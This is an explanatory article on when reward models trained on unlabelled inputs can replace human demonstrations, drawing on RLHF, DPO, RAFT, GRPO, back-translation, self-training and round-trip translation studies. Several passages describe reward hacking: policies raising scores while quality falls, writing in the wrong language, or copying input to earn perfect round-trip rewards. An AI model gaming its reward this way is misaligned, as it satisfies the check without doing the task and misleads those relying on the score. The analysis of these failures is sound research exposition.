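# When a reward model on unlabelled inputs can replace demonstrations, and when self-training amplifies errors

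## What does it mean to replace demonstrations with a reward model?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is a second stage of training that adapts the model to a job such as translating, following instructions or solving mathematics problems. The most direct method is to train the model to imitate demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an input, such as a German sentence, with a good output that somebody has to write, such as its English translation.

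The other method starts from unlabelled inputs, such as prompts, problems or source sentences, with no outputs or judgements attached. The model writes its own outputs, which are then scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a separate model trained on human judgements to give each input-output pair a number. Untranslated German text and user questions are plentiful, so if the scores are good enough, a developer can train on a large pool of inputs while paying for far fewer human-written outputs.

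Most working systems supplement demonstrations with a reward model rather than replace them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026) describes current practice as a sequence in which a model first imitates demonstrations, then trains on preferences, and then trains on rewards that a program can verify. The practical questions are therefore how many demonstrations are still needed when a model is also trained on scores, and what it takes to obtain those scores.

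### What each method optimises

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. Given an input x, the policy π produces each possible output y with probability π(y | x).

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrated outputs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

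L(π) = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

E is the average over all demonstrations (x, y). The loss is zero if the policy gives every demonstrated output a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. A language model builds its output one word or word fragment at a time, so each demonstration provides the correct next piece at every step.

Reward-driven training has a different objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in its usual form:

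maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x comes from the pool of unlabelled inputs and y comes from the policy itself. The reward r(x, y) is typically one number for the whole output. π₀ is the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero while the policy matches the starting model and grows as the two diverge, and a larger β penalises that divergence more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The penalty also limits overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

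The reward objective can be computed from an input x and a reward function r, without the output y that somebody has to write for the supervised loss. Using r saves the work of writing demonstrations, but it also causes most of the problems.

### Turning judgements into a score

The usual raw material for a reward model is the pairwise judgement: a person reads two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. As Rafailov and colleagues note, such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects them to a numerical score:

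P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points means 95%.

To fit the reward model, a developer minimises −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), averaged over all the judged pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is ordinary classification. The network is commonly a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same input, adding ten points to the score of every output for that input changes nothing. The scores therefore rank outputs for the same input, but they are a poor guide to whether the answer to one question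 is better than the answer to another.

The reward models for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the system that made this recipe standard, matched labellers' choices almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another, but still disagreed with the human choice in more than a quarter of cases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per input. In a test that held out groups of labellers, the reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

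Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the input. When the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula is written in terms of this policy, that term cancels, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly on the judged pairs.

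In its basic form, DPO learns only from pairs that somebody has judged, so it cannot use a large pool of unlabelled inputs. A reward model can use them by scoring new outputs for those inputs. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, trace the error of reward-trained policies to three sources: mistakes in the reward model, too few outputs per input, and too few inputs. Sampling fresh outputs helps with the second and adding unlabelled inputs helps with the third, but correcting the reward model requires more judgements. The extra inputs did improve the policy in their experiments, which used small artificial decision problems, not language tasks.

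### RAFT and GRPO

The simplest way to train on a reward is to keep the best output and imitate it. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), set out the loop:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled inputs and sample k outputs for each from the current policy.
2. Score all the outputs and keep the highest-scoring one for each input.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept outputs with the supervised loss, then return to step 1 with the improved policy.

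The third step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations sampled from the policy and selected by their reward scores. Selection depends only on the ranking, so the scale of the scores makes no difference. A developer who wants to penalize divergence from the starting model can subtract the penalty from each score before ranking.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, ran this loop on translation with batches of 1,024 source sentences and k = 8. Each round produced 8,192 candidate translations and kept 1,024. Their reward came from a quality estimation model, a reward model that scores a translation against the source sentence without a reference translation. The starting policy had learned from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). After that, training used only text in the source language.

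Selection is limited to outputs the policy already produces. If the policy writes a good output one time in ten, the chance that eight samples include at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%, and the loop mostly trains the policy to imitate the least bad of its failures. Researchers call the probability that a policy already gives to good outputs its coverage, and the remaining demonstrations are needed mainly to provide enough of it.

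RAFT discards everything but the winner. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also learns from the losers. It samples a group of outputs for one input, scores them, and gives each output i an advantage:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, and it limits how far a single update can go. Suppose two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on training for that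 input.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. According to *OR Else* (2026), the original GRPO objective has a bias that can favour longer outputs, and a later variant called Dr. GRPO corrects it.

### Who supplies the knowledge

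Both algorithms accept any number as a reward. Projects differ in where the knowledge behind that number comes from, and there are four common sources.

The knowledge in a learned reward model comes from the people, or the stronger model, whose judgements it was trained on. The reward model extends those judgements to new outputs, and it can be wrong about them.

A checker is a program or a reference answer used to decide whether an output is correct, such as a set of tests for computer code. Its knowledge comes from whoever wrote the tests or the answer. A mathematics problem with its final answer attached is not strictly an unlabelled input, because someone had to find the answer, but no one had to write out a solution. Checkers and learned reward models are not always distinct, since a reward model can learn from a checker. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from the verdicts of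 a rule that checked answers, so its knowledge came from that rule rather than from human preferences.

The policy can also score its own outputs. A majority-vote reward samples several outputs, finds the most frequent answer, and gives 1 to every output that agrees with it and 0 to the rest. Other versions reward outputs to which the model already gives high probability. None of these rewards uses outside evidence that the answer is correct. This kind of training, called sharpening, moves probability towards outputs that were already likely, which helps on inputs where the most likely answer is correct and does harm on the others.

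The last source is the input itself. A system can translate an English sentence into French, translate the French back, and reward the French version if the result matches the original. The original sentence serves as the answer key, so the method needs no labels. But the test is easy to pass without translating, because a "translation" that copies the English word for word would reconstruct it perfectly.

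Self-training means training a model on outputs or labels that it produced itself. By that definition RAFT is self-training too, with an outside selector between the writing and the learning. In its classic form there is no outside selector. The model labels a pool of unlabelled inputs, usually keeps the labels to which it gives the highest probability, and then treats them as true. These are pseudo-labels, and the knowledge in them comes from the model's own confidence. (Back-translation, which makes training pairs by translating real target-language text back into the source language, differs in that the output side of each pair is genuine text.)

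### Counting the labels

In an example with invented prices, one team buys 1,000 written demonstrations at $6 each, for $6,000. Another buys 3,000 pairwise judgements at $1 each and collects 50,000 unlabelled inputs at one cent each, including generating and scoring the outputs, for $3,500. The second team also needs a policy whose outputs are worth judging, so it buys 200 demonstrations to train one, which brings its total to $4,700.

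| | Invented price | Demonstrations only | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | $6 | 1,000 ($6,000) | 200 ($1,200) |
| Judgements | $1 | none | 3,000 ($3,000) |
| Unlabelled inputs | $0.01 | none | 50,000 ($500) |
| Total cost | | $6,000 | $4,700 |
| Human labels | | 1,000 | 3,200 |

The reward route saves 800 demonstrations and $1,300 but uses more than three times as many human labels. The 50,000 inputs are unlabelled, but the reward that makes them useful depends on the 3,000 judgements. The table also assumes that both teams get equally good models, which only experiments can test.

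The saving depends heavily on the prices. With judgements at $1, the reward route is cheaper only if a demonstration costs more than about $4.38. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a judgement. At $0.75 per demonstration and $0.67 per judgement, the first team would spend $750 and the second $2,660. Other published prices for a judgement vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts a judged pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for between ten seconds and five minutes of work. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues divide an earlier project's bill for crowdworkers by the number of examples it produced and get about $1.30. Even at $0.10 per judgement, the reward route in this example would cost more than demonstrations at $0.75. To justify the reward route on price alone, outputs must take much more time or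 expertise to write than to judge. Otherwise, it has to be justified by better results.

Computation adds little to the total cost for models of modest size. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports training costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example for models of one to eight billion parameters, thousands of times less than the cost of a human label. These figures leave out most of the cost of sampling many outputs per input, so the example allows a full cent for computation.

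The 200 starting demonstrations matter because a model that has seen none may gain little from later training. Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to such models and got little improvement in mathematics, partly because the models often answered in a word or phrase with no working. When they spent less than a tenth of the label budget on demonstrations before applying DPO, results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose by 15 to 20%. However, some recent reasoning models have improved through reinforcement learning with no demonstrations beforehand.

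InstructGPT's training data was divided in the same way as the second team's budget, but in different proportions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 "without any human labels" for the reward-driven stage. The unlabelled pool was smaller than the two labelled pools combined, so the reward model supplemented the demonstrations more than it replaced them.

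Models have since taken over some of the labelling that people used to do. According to Lambert, stronger models now produce better demonstrations at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per judgement from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Banerjee and colleagues used openly available models to produce preference pairs for one to two cents per pair. At these prices, the choice between demonstrations and judgements hardly affects a budget. Both still require a source of knowledge, which in these cases is another model.

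### How translation studies measure quality

Much of the evidence on unlabelled inputs comes from machine translation, where translations are scored with metrics such as BLEU, chrF++, COMET and BLEURT. BLEU counts how many of a translation's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises translations that are too short. chrF++ compares short character sequences as well as single words and word pairs, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less than a wrong word does. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained on human ratings. Both compare the translation with the reference, but COMET also uses the source text. The four metrics use different scales, so a two-point gain on one is a poor guide to the gain on another.

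He and colleagues prefer neural scores to BLEU because these track human opinion better, but evaluating with them is risky when the reward is also a neural score. The quality estimation models in their main experiments belong to the COMET family, and in one run COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18, because the system had begun to write in the wrong language. They used BLEURT as their main measure and added human evaluation.

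## What did back-translation and self-training show about unlabelled text?

Translation researchers were short of demonstrations long before reward models became common. Translated sentence pairs were scarce for most languages, while newspapers and websites supplied vast amounts of text in a single language. For a translation system, text in the source language provides unlabelled inputs, and text in the target language provides good outputs whose inputs are missing. Experiments between 2015 and 2019 showed that it is usually safer for a machine to generate missing inputs than missing outputs.

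### One German sentence used in two ways

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, applied back-translation to neural networks. To improve an English-to-German system, they took four steps:

1. They trained a German-to-English system on the sentence pairs they had.
2. They used it to translate ordinary German text into English.
3. They paired each machine-made English sentence, as the input, with the original German sentence, as the output.
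4. They mixed these pairs with the human-translated ones and trained the English-to-German system on all of them with the usual supervised loss.

*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of a translation error. The German sentence *Diese gegensätzlichen Auffassungen von Fairness liegen nicht nur der politischen Debatte zugrunde* means that competing ideas of fairness underlie more than just the political debate. The machine translated it as "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate", which wrongly makes the debate a basis for the ideas. In back-translation, this faulty English becomes the input, and the original German is the output to be learned. The English-to-German system therefore learns to translate slightly wrong English into correct German written by a person.

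Now suppose a developer wants a German-to-English system and uses forward self-training. The German sentence is the unlabelled input and the machine's English translation is the pseudo-label, so if the machine makes the same mistake as before, the new system learns to reverse the meaning too.

Sennrich and colleagues had 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs. They added 3.6 million back-translated German sentences for English to German and 4.2 million back-translated English sentences for German to English, and scores rose by 2.8 to 3.7 BLEU points. For Turkish to English, they had only 320,000 pairs and added 3.2 million back-translated English sentences, and scores rose by 2.1 to 3.4 points.

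Much of this gain came from the machine-made inputs, despite their errors. When Sennrich and colleagues paired the German sentences with a meaningless placeholder as input, single English-to-German systems gained only 0.4 to 0.5 points. Too many placeholder examples also made the network unlearn its use of the source sentence. Some of the gain did not depend on new text. Back-translating the English half of the existing Turkish pairs, which adds no new English sentences, gained 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.7 from back-translating new text.

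Better back-translations helped surprisingly little. German-to-English systems that scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3 BLEU produced the training inputs for English-to-German systems that scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6, compared with 23.6 without back-translation. But the back-translation system does need some minimum quality. In *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation*, Hoang, Koehn and colleagues (2018) stopped training some of their back-translation systems early. Those that scored 10.6 BLEU into German and 14.5 into English brought no gain, while fully trained systems, at 23.7 and 29.1, brought gains of 2.9 and 2.2 points.

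### When worse inputs make a better system

Edunov and colleagues went further and made the inputs worse on purpose. Translation systems usually use beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and ends near the most probable sentence. Edunov and colleagues tried replacing it with sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. On the fairness sentence, sampling added a "Mr President" that isn't in the German. They also tried damaging the beam-search output by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler and shuffling the rest by up to three positions. This turned the same sentence into "conflicting BLANK interpretations BLANK are of not BLANK based on the political debate".

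An English-to-German system trained on 5.2 million real sentence pairs averaged 31.0 BLEU over five test sets. Adding 24 million back-translated sentences raised the average to 31.8 when they were generated with beam search, 33.4 when noise was added to the beam-search output, and 33.5 when they were sampled. The gain with beam search was about a third of the gain with sampling.

Edunov and colleagues attribute this to how predictable the inputs are. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Human English scored 75, beam-search English 72, sampled English 500 and the damaged version 2,824. Beam-search English is so regular that the system soon predicts the German from it easily and then has little left to learn. Varied or damaged inputs keep the task difficult and expose the system to more of the rewordings it will encounter in use.

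The result reverses when there are few real pairs. With only 80,000 pairs, the German-to-English system scored 13.5 BLEU, and beam search gave better training data than sampling. Translations from such a weak model convey little of the German, and sampling's random choices probably destroy much of what is left. Sampling gave better training data with 640,000 pairs and with 5.2 million.

In another experiment, Edunov and colleagues trained a system on 640,000 real pairs, then added the remaining four and a half million or so, either unchanged or with machine-generated English inputs replacing the human-written ones and the German kept the same. The synthetic pairs achieved 83% of the real pairs' gain on news text and 67% on a mixed test set. With 226 million German sentences, the method reached 35.0 BLEU on a standard test, and a combination of six such systems ranked first in the human evaluation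 at a 2018 translation competition.

### Which half of the network learns

In *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, Burlot and Yvon (2019) compared both uses of unlabelled text under the same conditions. They trained systems on about four million general sentence pairs, then continued training with nearly two million sentences from the European Parliament, varying only the source and target text of the new pairs. The table gives BLEU scores on one parliamentary test set.

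| New training pairs | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 21.36 |
| Placeholder input, real output | 30.89 | 21.73 |
| Copy of the output as input, real output | 32.01 | 22.58 |
| The same copy with noise added, real output | 31.87 | 22.92 |
| Real input, machine output (self-training) | 31.93 | 21.97 |
| Machine input, real output (back-translation) | 33.30 | 23.00 |
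| Real input, real output | 35.10 | 26.74 |

Burlot and Yvon describe self-training as about half as good as back-translation, but on this test its gains were closer to a third of back-translation's. Back-translation achieved 53% of the real pairs' gain in French and only 30% in German, well below what Edunov and colleagues measured. The value of synthetic pairs relative to real ones clearly varies a great deal with the languages and the set-up.

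The copied inputs show how little the input side needs to contain. Burlot and Yvon used the French or German sentence as its own input, tagging each word so that the system could not confuse it with English. The system learned to copy almost perfectly, and although copying is useless as translation, the system became better at translating English. In German, copies with some words deleted and reordered nearly matched back-translation, and they did not require running a second translation system over two million sentences.

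To find out where the improvement occurred, Burlot and Yvon froze parts of the network during the second stage. With back-translated pairs, freezing the encoder, which processes the input, lowered the score by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 with real pairs. With self-training, freezing the decoder, which generates the output, lowered it by 0.1 points or less. Most of the learning therefore took place in the half of the network that handled real text, which was the decoder in back-translation and the encoder in self-training.

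Burlot and Yvon credit part of back-translation's success to the regularity of machine-made text, which Edunov and colleagues blame for its limits. Machine-made English was shorter and simpler than human English, and its word order followed the French or German more closely, which makes pairs easier to learn from. When Burlot and Yvon trained on ten million words of real pairs, choosing the pairs with the most similar word order instead of random ones raised the French score from 32.1 to 33.5. The two accounts could both be right if models learn quickly from regular pairs but soon have little left to learn from them. Burlot and Yvon's training curves fit this explanation, since progress on back-translated pairs soon levelled off, while progress on real pairs continued beyond 400,000 training steps.

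### Why training on one's own outputs helps at all

Self-training did produce gains, and this needs explaining, because in theory a model should learn nothing from its own samples. For a given input x, the average change that training on such samples makes to the policy π is proportional to

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible outputs y and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so the individual pushes cancel.

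He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, trained an English-to-German system on 100,000 sentence pairs, and it scored 15.6 BLEU. They then used it to translate 3.8 million English sentences, trained it on all of its own translations, and trained it again on the 100,000 real pairs. One round of this raised the score to 17.5.

They traced the gain to two ways in which practice departs from the formula. Beam search favours the most probable translations, so the pseudo-labels are not a fair sample of the model's outputs. The larger effect came from dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random part of the network's internal values at each training step. The model writes its pseudo-labels with the whole network and then has to reproduce them with a damaged one. He, Gu and colleagues also tried damaging the input by deleting, masking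 and shuffling words. These are the scores after one round, including the final training on real pairs:

| How the pseudo-labels were used | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled translations | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Beam-search translations | 17.5 | 16.3 |
| Beam-search translations, damaged inputs | 19.3 | 17.9 |

The formula describes sampling without dropout. In that case, the score before the final stage was 15.5, almost the same as the system's starting score.

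Noise helps because it forces the model to give similar inputs similar outputs. He, Gu and colleagues showed this on a small task, adding two numbers between 0 and 99, with 250 solved sums and 4,000 unsolved ones. Self-training cut the average error from 7.6 to 6.2, and adding noise by swapping the two numbers cut it to 4.5. This smoothing corrected isolated wrong sums, but it also spoiled some right answers that had wrong neighbours. He, Gu and colleagues therefore do not expect pseudo-labels to help reliably until the model trains on real pairs again. In translation, that final training on real pairs contributed 2.7 of the 19.3 points.

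New inputs were also essential. The same procedure gained 3.7 points with 3.8 million new sentences, but only 0.4 with the 100,000 sentences the system had already been trained on. The pseudo-labels contained no outside knowledge of German. The new sentences exposed the model to the kind of English it would have to translate, and adding noise built in the assumption that similar sentences should have similar translations.

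After three rounds, noisy self-training reached 21.4 BLEU, compared with 20.5 for back-translation. This is not a clear counterexample to the advantage of real outputs, because He, Gu and colleagues generated the back-translated inputs by unrestricted sampling, which Edunov and colleagues found worse than beam search when real pairs are this scarce. On summarisation, self-training also did better with 100,000 real pairs, but back-translation did better with 640,000. The evidence supports noisy self-training as a serious competitor to back-translation when demonstrations are few, provided that training ends with the real ones.

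### From repeated back-translation to a round-trip reward

Back-translation improves the English-to-German system, which can then produce better inputs for training the German-to-English system. Hoang and colleagues called repeating this process iterative back-translation. In each round, one system translates real text in its source language, and the other trains with that translation as input and the real text as the target output. A second round added about 1.1 points in both directions between German and English. With 100,000 French–English pairs, the score for translation into English rose from 16.7 to 22.1 with ordinary back-translation, then to 22.5 and 22.6 with further rounds. The gains soon levelled off, but errors did not accumulate. Each round changes only the inputs and keeps the human-written outputs.

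Dual learning joins the two systems in a single loop and adds a reward. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, started from a real sentence x, say in English, and had one model propose a French translation y. The reward was

r = α · log P(y) + (1 − α) · log P(x | y)

Here P(y) is the probability that a French language model assigns to the translation y, and P(x | y) is the probability that the French-to-English model assigns to the original sentence x given y. Reinforcement learning trains the English-to-French model on this reward. The French-to-English model learns to produce the real sentence x from the machine translation y, which is back-translation again. The procedure also starts from French sentences, with the roles exchanged.

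With dual learning and 1.2 million sentence pairs, Xia and colleagues raised French-to-English translation from 22.3 to 27.5 BLEU, matching an ordinary system trained on all 12 million pairs. English-to-French translation rose from 25.3 to 28.7, short of the 29.9 reached with the full data. Taken at face value, dual learning replaced nine-tenths of the demonstrations for French to English. But Hoang and colleagues experimented extensively with their own implementation and got no gains, while *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) describes a strong system that used dual learning along with several other techniques.

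In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the score for English sentences translated into French and back rose by 21 points, far more than the translations themselves, which improved by 3.4 points into French and 5.2 into English. Some of the extra improvement came from wording that is easy to translate back. For "The majority of the growth", the system first wrote *La plus grande partie de la croissance*, which came back as "Most of the growth". After training it wrote *La majorité de la croissance*, which came back as "The majority of growth". Both French versions are acceptable, but the reward favours the more literal one.

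A recent version relies on the round trip alone. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, started from No Language Left Behind, a model that already translates between some 200 languages, and used 6,000 English sentences with no translations attached. The model translates each sentence into the other language and back, and the reward is the chrF++ similarity between the original English and the English that returns. GRPO trains the model on the return leg. One network handles both directions, so the outward translations change with it. These are the chrF++ scores for translation out of English with the smaller of two models, which has 600 million parameters:

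| Language | Before | Back-translation | Round-trip reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Dyula | 18.0 | 20.1 | 22.5 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 53.3 | 52.8 |
| Average | 33.5 | 36.2 | 36.5 |

With the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter model, back-translation scored slightly higher than the reward, 38.4 to 38.2. A near tie is a good result for the reward, because back-translation used real sentences in the six languages and the reward used only English. But the model had already seen all six languages in its original training. The reward probably drew out knowledge the model had learned from real text, and these experiments give little reason to expect the same result from a model that has never seen the language.

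### Perfect scores without translation

Copying the input gives a perfect round trip, and Xia and colleagues' reward can strongly favour it. The reward is a weighted average of the translation's log-probability under a language model and the log-probability that the reverse model recovers the original sentence. The language model's weight, α, is only 0.005. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real French translation of an English sentence has a log-probability of −60 under the language model, and that the reverse model recovers the English with a log-probability of −20. The reward is about −20.2. The untranslated English sentence is very improbable as French, at say −200, but a reverse model that has learned to copy recovers it with a log-probability of −1, so its reward is about −2.0. The language model is supposed to rule out sentences that are not French, but its weight is too small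 to do so here.

Neither experiment ended in wholesale copying. Attia and Fikri compared the translations out of English with human references, and an English copy would have scored badly against a reference in Aymara. After training, the translations also got higher naturalness scores from a separate language model in five of the six languages, and slightly lower scores in Bhojpuri. Both projects began with competent translation models that seldom copy. This protects the system at the start, but a few accidental copies with high rewards could make copying more common.

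Partial copying is harder to notice. Older statistical systems often left unfamiliar words untranslated, so those words came back unchanged after the round trip. According to Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, this made round-trip scores a poor guide to quality, but the scores predict quality well for neural systems. That finding applies to systems that have not trained on the score. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model trained only on scores from the COMET family increased its reward while its BLEU score fell, because it had started paraphrasing vaguely and copying words from the source. The remedy was to add BLEU, which requires human reference translations, to the reward. Similarly, when Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with the learned metric BLEURT, the reward rose but the Aymara translations got worse.

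Back-translation can help even when the source side is only a copy of the target. When Burlot and Yvon paired German sentences with plain, untagged copies of themselves, the English-to-German system still gained 0.8 points, because it was learning to write German. A policy that earns its reward by copying its English input learns to write English instead. The German sentences were unlabelled only in that nobody had translated them. People had written them, so each one gave the system a good output to learn from word by word. In a reward-driven loop, the pool contains only inputs, so the policy has to learn what a good output is from the score or from its earlier training.

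## How can a reward model help when it adds no new information?

A reward model's scores for new outputs come from the human judgements it was trained on and from what the network learned in pretraining. A policy could have learned from both directly, so it is puzzling that training a reward model first helps.

The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes the puzzle exact. Let W stand for what people want, D for their recorded judgements, and S for the scores calculated from those judgements. If S depends on W only through D, then

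I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Calculation can lose information about people's preferences, but it cannot create any. Sampling more outputs from the policy doesn't change this, because people never judge those outputs. Unlabelled inputs do contain something new, namely what users ask or which sentences need translating, but they don't show which answers people would prefer.

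### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. They treat a policy as a reward model by using its log-probabilities as scores. The direct route then picks, from the set Π of available policies, the one that minimises

−Σ log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) )

where y⁺ is the preferred output, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the sum runs over all judged pairs. This is DPO without the comparison to a starting model. The two-stage route minimises the same loss with r(x, y) in place of log π(y | x), which gives a reward model r̂ from a set R. It then picks the policy that maximises

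E[ r̂(x, y) ] + H(π)

Here H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y | x). It is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more outputs. If R = { log π : π ∈ Π }, reward models and policies can express the same functions, and both routes return the same policy.

Both routes minimise the same loss over the same functions, so r̂ equals log π̂, where π̂ is the policy from the direct route. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives each output a probability proportional to exp r̂(x, y), which equals π̂(y | x), so both routes produce the same policy.

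Suppose a post has only two possible summaries, A and B, and judges prefer A in three comparisons out of four. Direct training produces a policy that writes A 75% of the time. A reward model scores A log 3, or about 1.1 points, above B, and the best policy for that reward also writes A 75% of the time.

The theorem holds for any number of judgements, but it has three main assumptions:

- The reward models and the policies can express exactly the same functions.
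- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- No KL penalty ties the policy to a starting model.

A second theorem includes the KL penalty again. It also assumes that Π contains the best of all possible policies, both with and without the penalty.

### The same data with different results

To see whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and kept the two routes as similar as they could:

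1. They fine-tuned a model on about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries.
2. For the direct route, they applied DPO to this model, using judged pairs of summaries for about 93,000 posts.
3. For the other route, they trained a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same pairs.
4. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The best and worst formed a new pair, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs with the same settings as before.

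GPT-4o judged the results on 600 other posts. The method that used the reward model won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had fewer human judgements. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO on the human pairs, with no new human judgements. A second pass over the human pairs improved the policy less.

### Explanations that fall short

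One common explanation, that a policy learns more from outputs it is likely to write, doesn't show where the benefit comes from, because the labels on those outputs still come from the old judgements. In principle, one could calculate the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the policy.

A refined version of this idea is that the new pairs, although redundant, make a good policy easier to find. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding the posts from the demonstration set as unlabelled inputs, and the win rate barely changed. They describe the addition as nearly tripling the training data, but their dataset sizes imply an increase from 93,000 to 210,000 posts, or about 2.3 times as many.

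Reward models may be better than policies at learning from varied data. One test of this used a narrow dataset in which a single policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. Training with a reward model now only matched DPO when it started from the original fine-tuned model, but it still brought a further gain when it started from the DPO policy.

Reward models may also generalise better than policies. In these experiments, the separate reward model predicted held-out judgements better than the policy's own log-probabilities did, and it was better at picking the best of many new summaries. But both networks had the same starting point and the same data, so this difference still needs explaining.

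*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on coverage. Suppose the starting model π₀ writes only outputs A and B, so people judge only those two. DPO's loss then involves only A and B, and a policy that fits them almost perfectly can still give some probability to a third output, C. Reward-driven training samples from the policy, so the KL penalty applies whenever the policy produces C.

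Their theorems measure coverage by the largest value of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). DPO's guarantee requires a limit on this ratio for every policy. If the reward model's scores have a fixed range, training with a reward model requires the limit only for policies close to π₀. They therefore added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on the policy's own outputs without any reward scores. On the same summarisation task, this raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion.

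This still fell short of the results others had reported for PPO with a reward model. Swamy and colleagues also found a gap, even though they used the same penalty on both of their routes. Coverage therefore probably explains only part of the advantage.

### Why a goal can be easier to learn than a route

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation called the generation-verification gap, which exists when judging an output is easier to learn than producing a good one. They mention a maze as an example, which some invented numbers can make concrete.

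Suppose a maze has 200 junctions, and a policy given the map must find the exit from any of them. A good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A reward model given both the map and the route might learn these two conditions from a few dozen comparisons. A demonstration gives the right turn only at the junctions it passes. If each demonstration passes ten junctions, covering the maze takes at least 20 of them, and in practice many more, because routes to the same exit overlap and rarely visit the remote corners.

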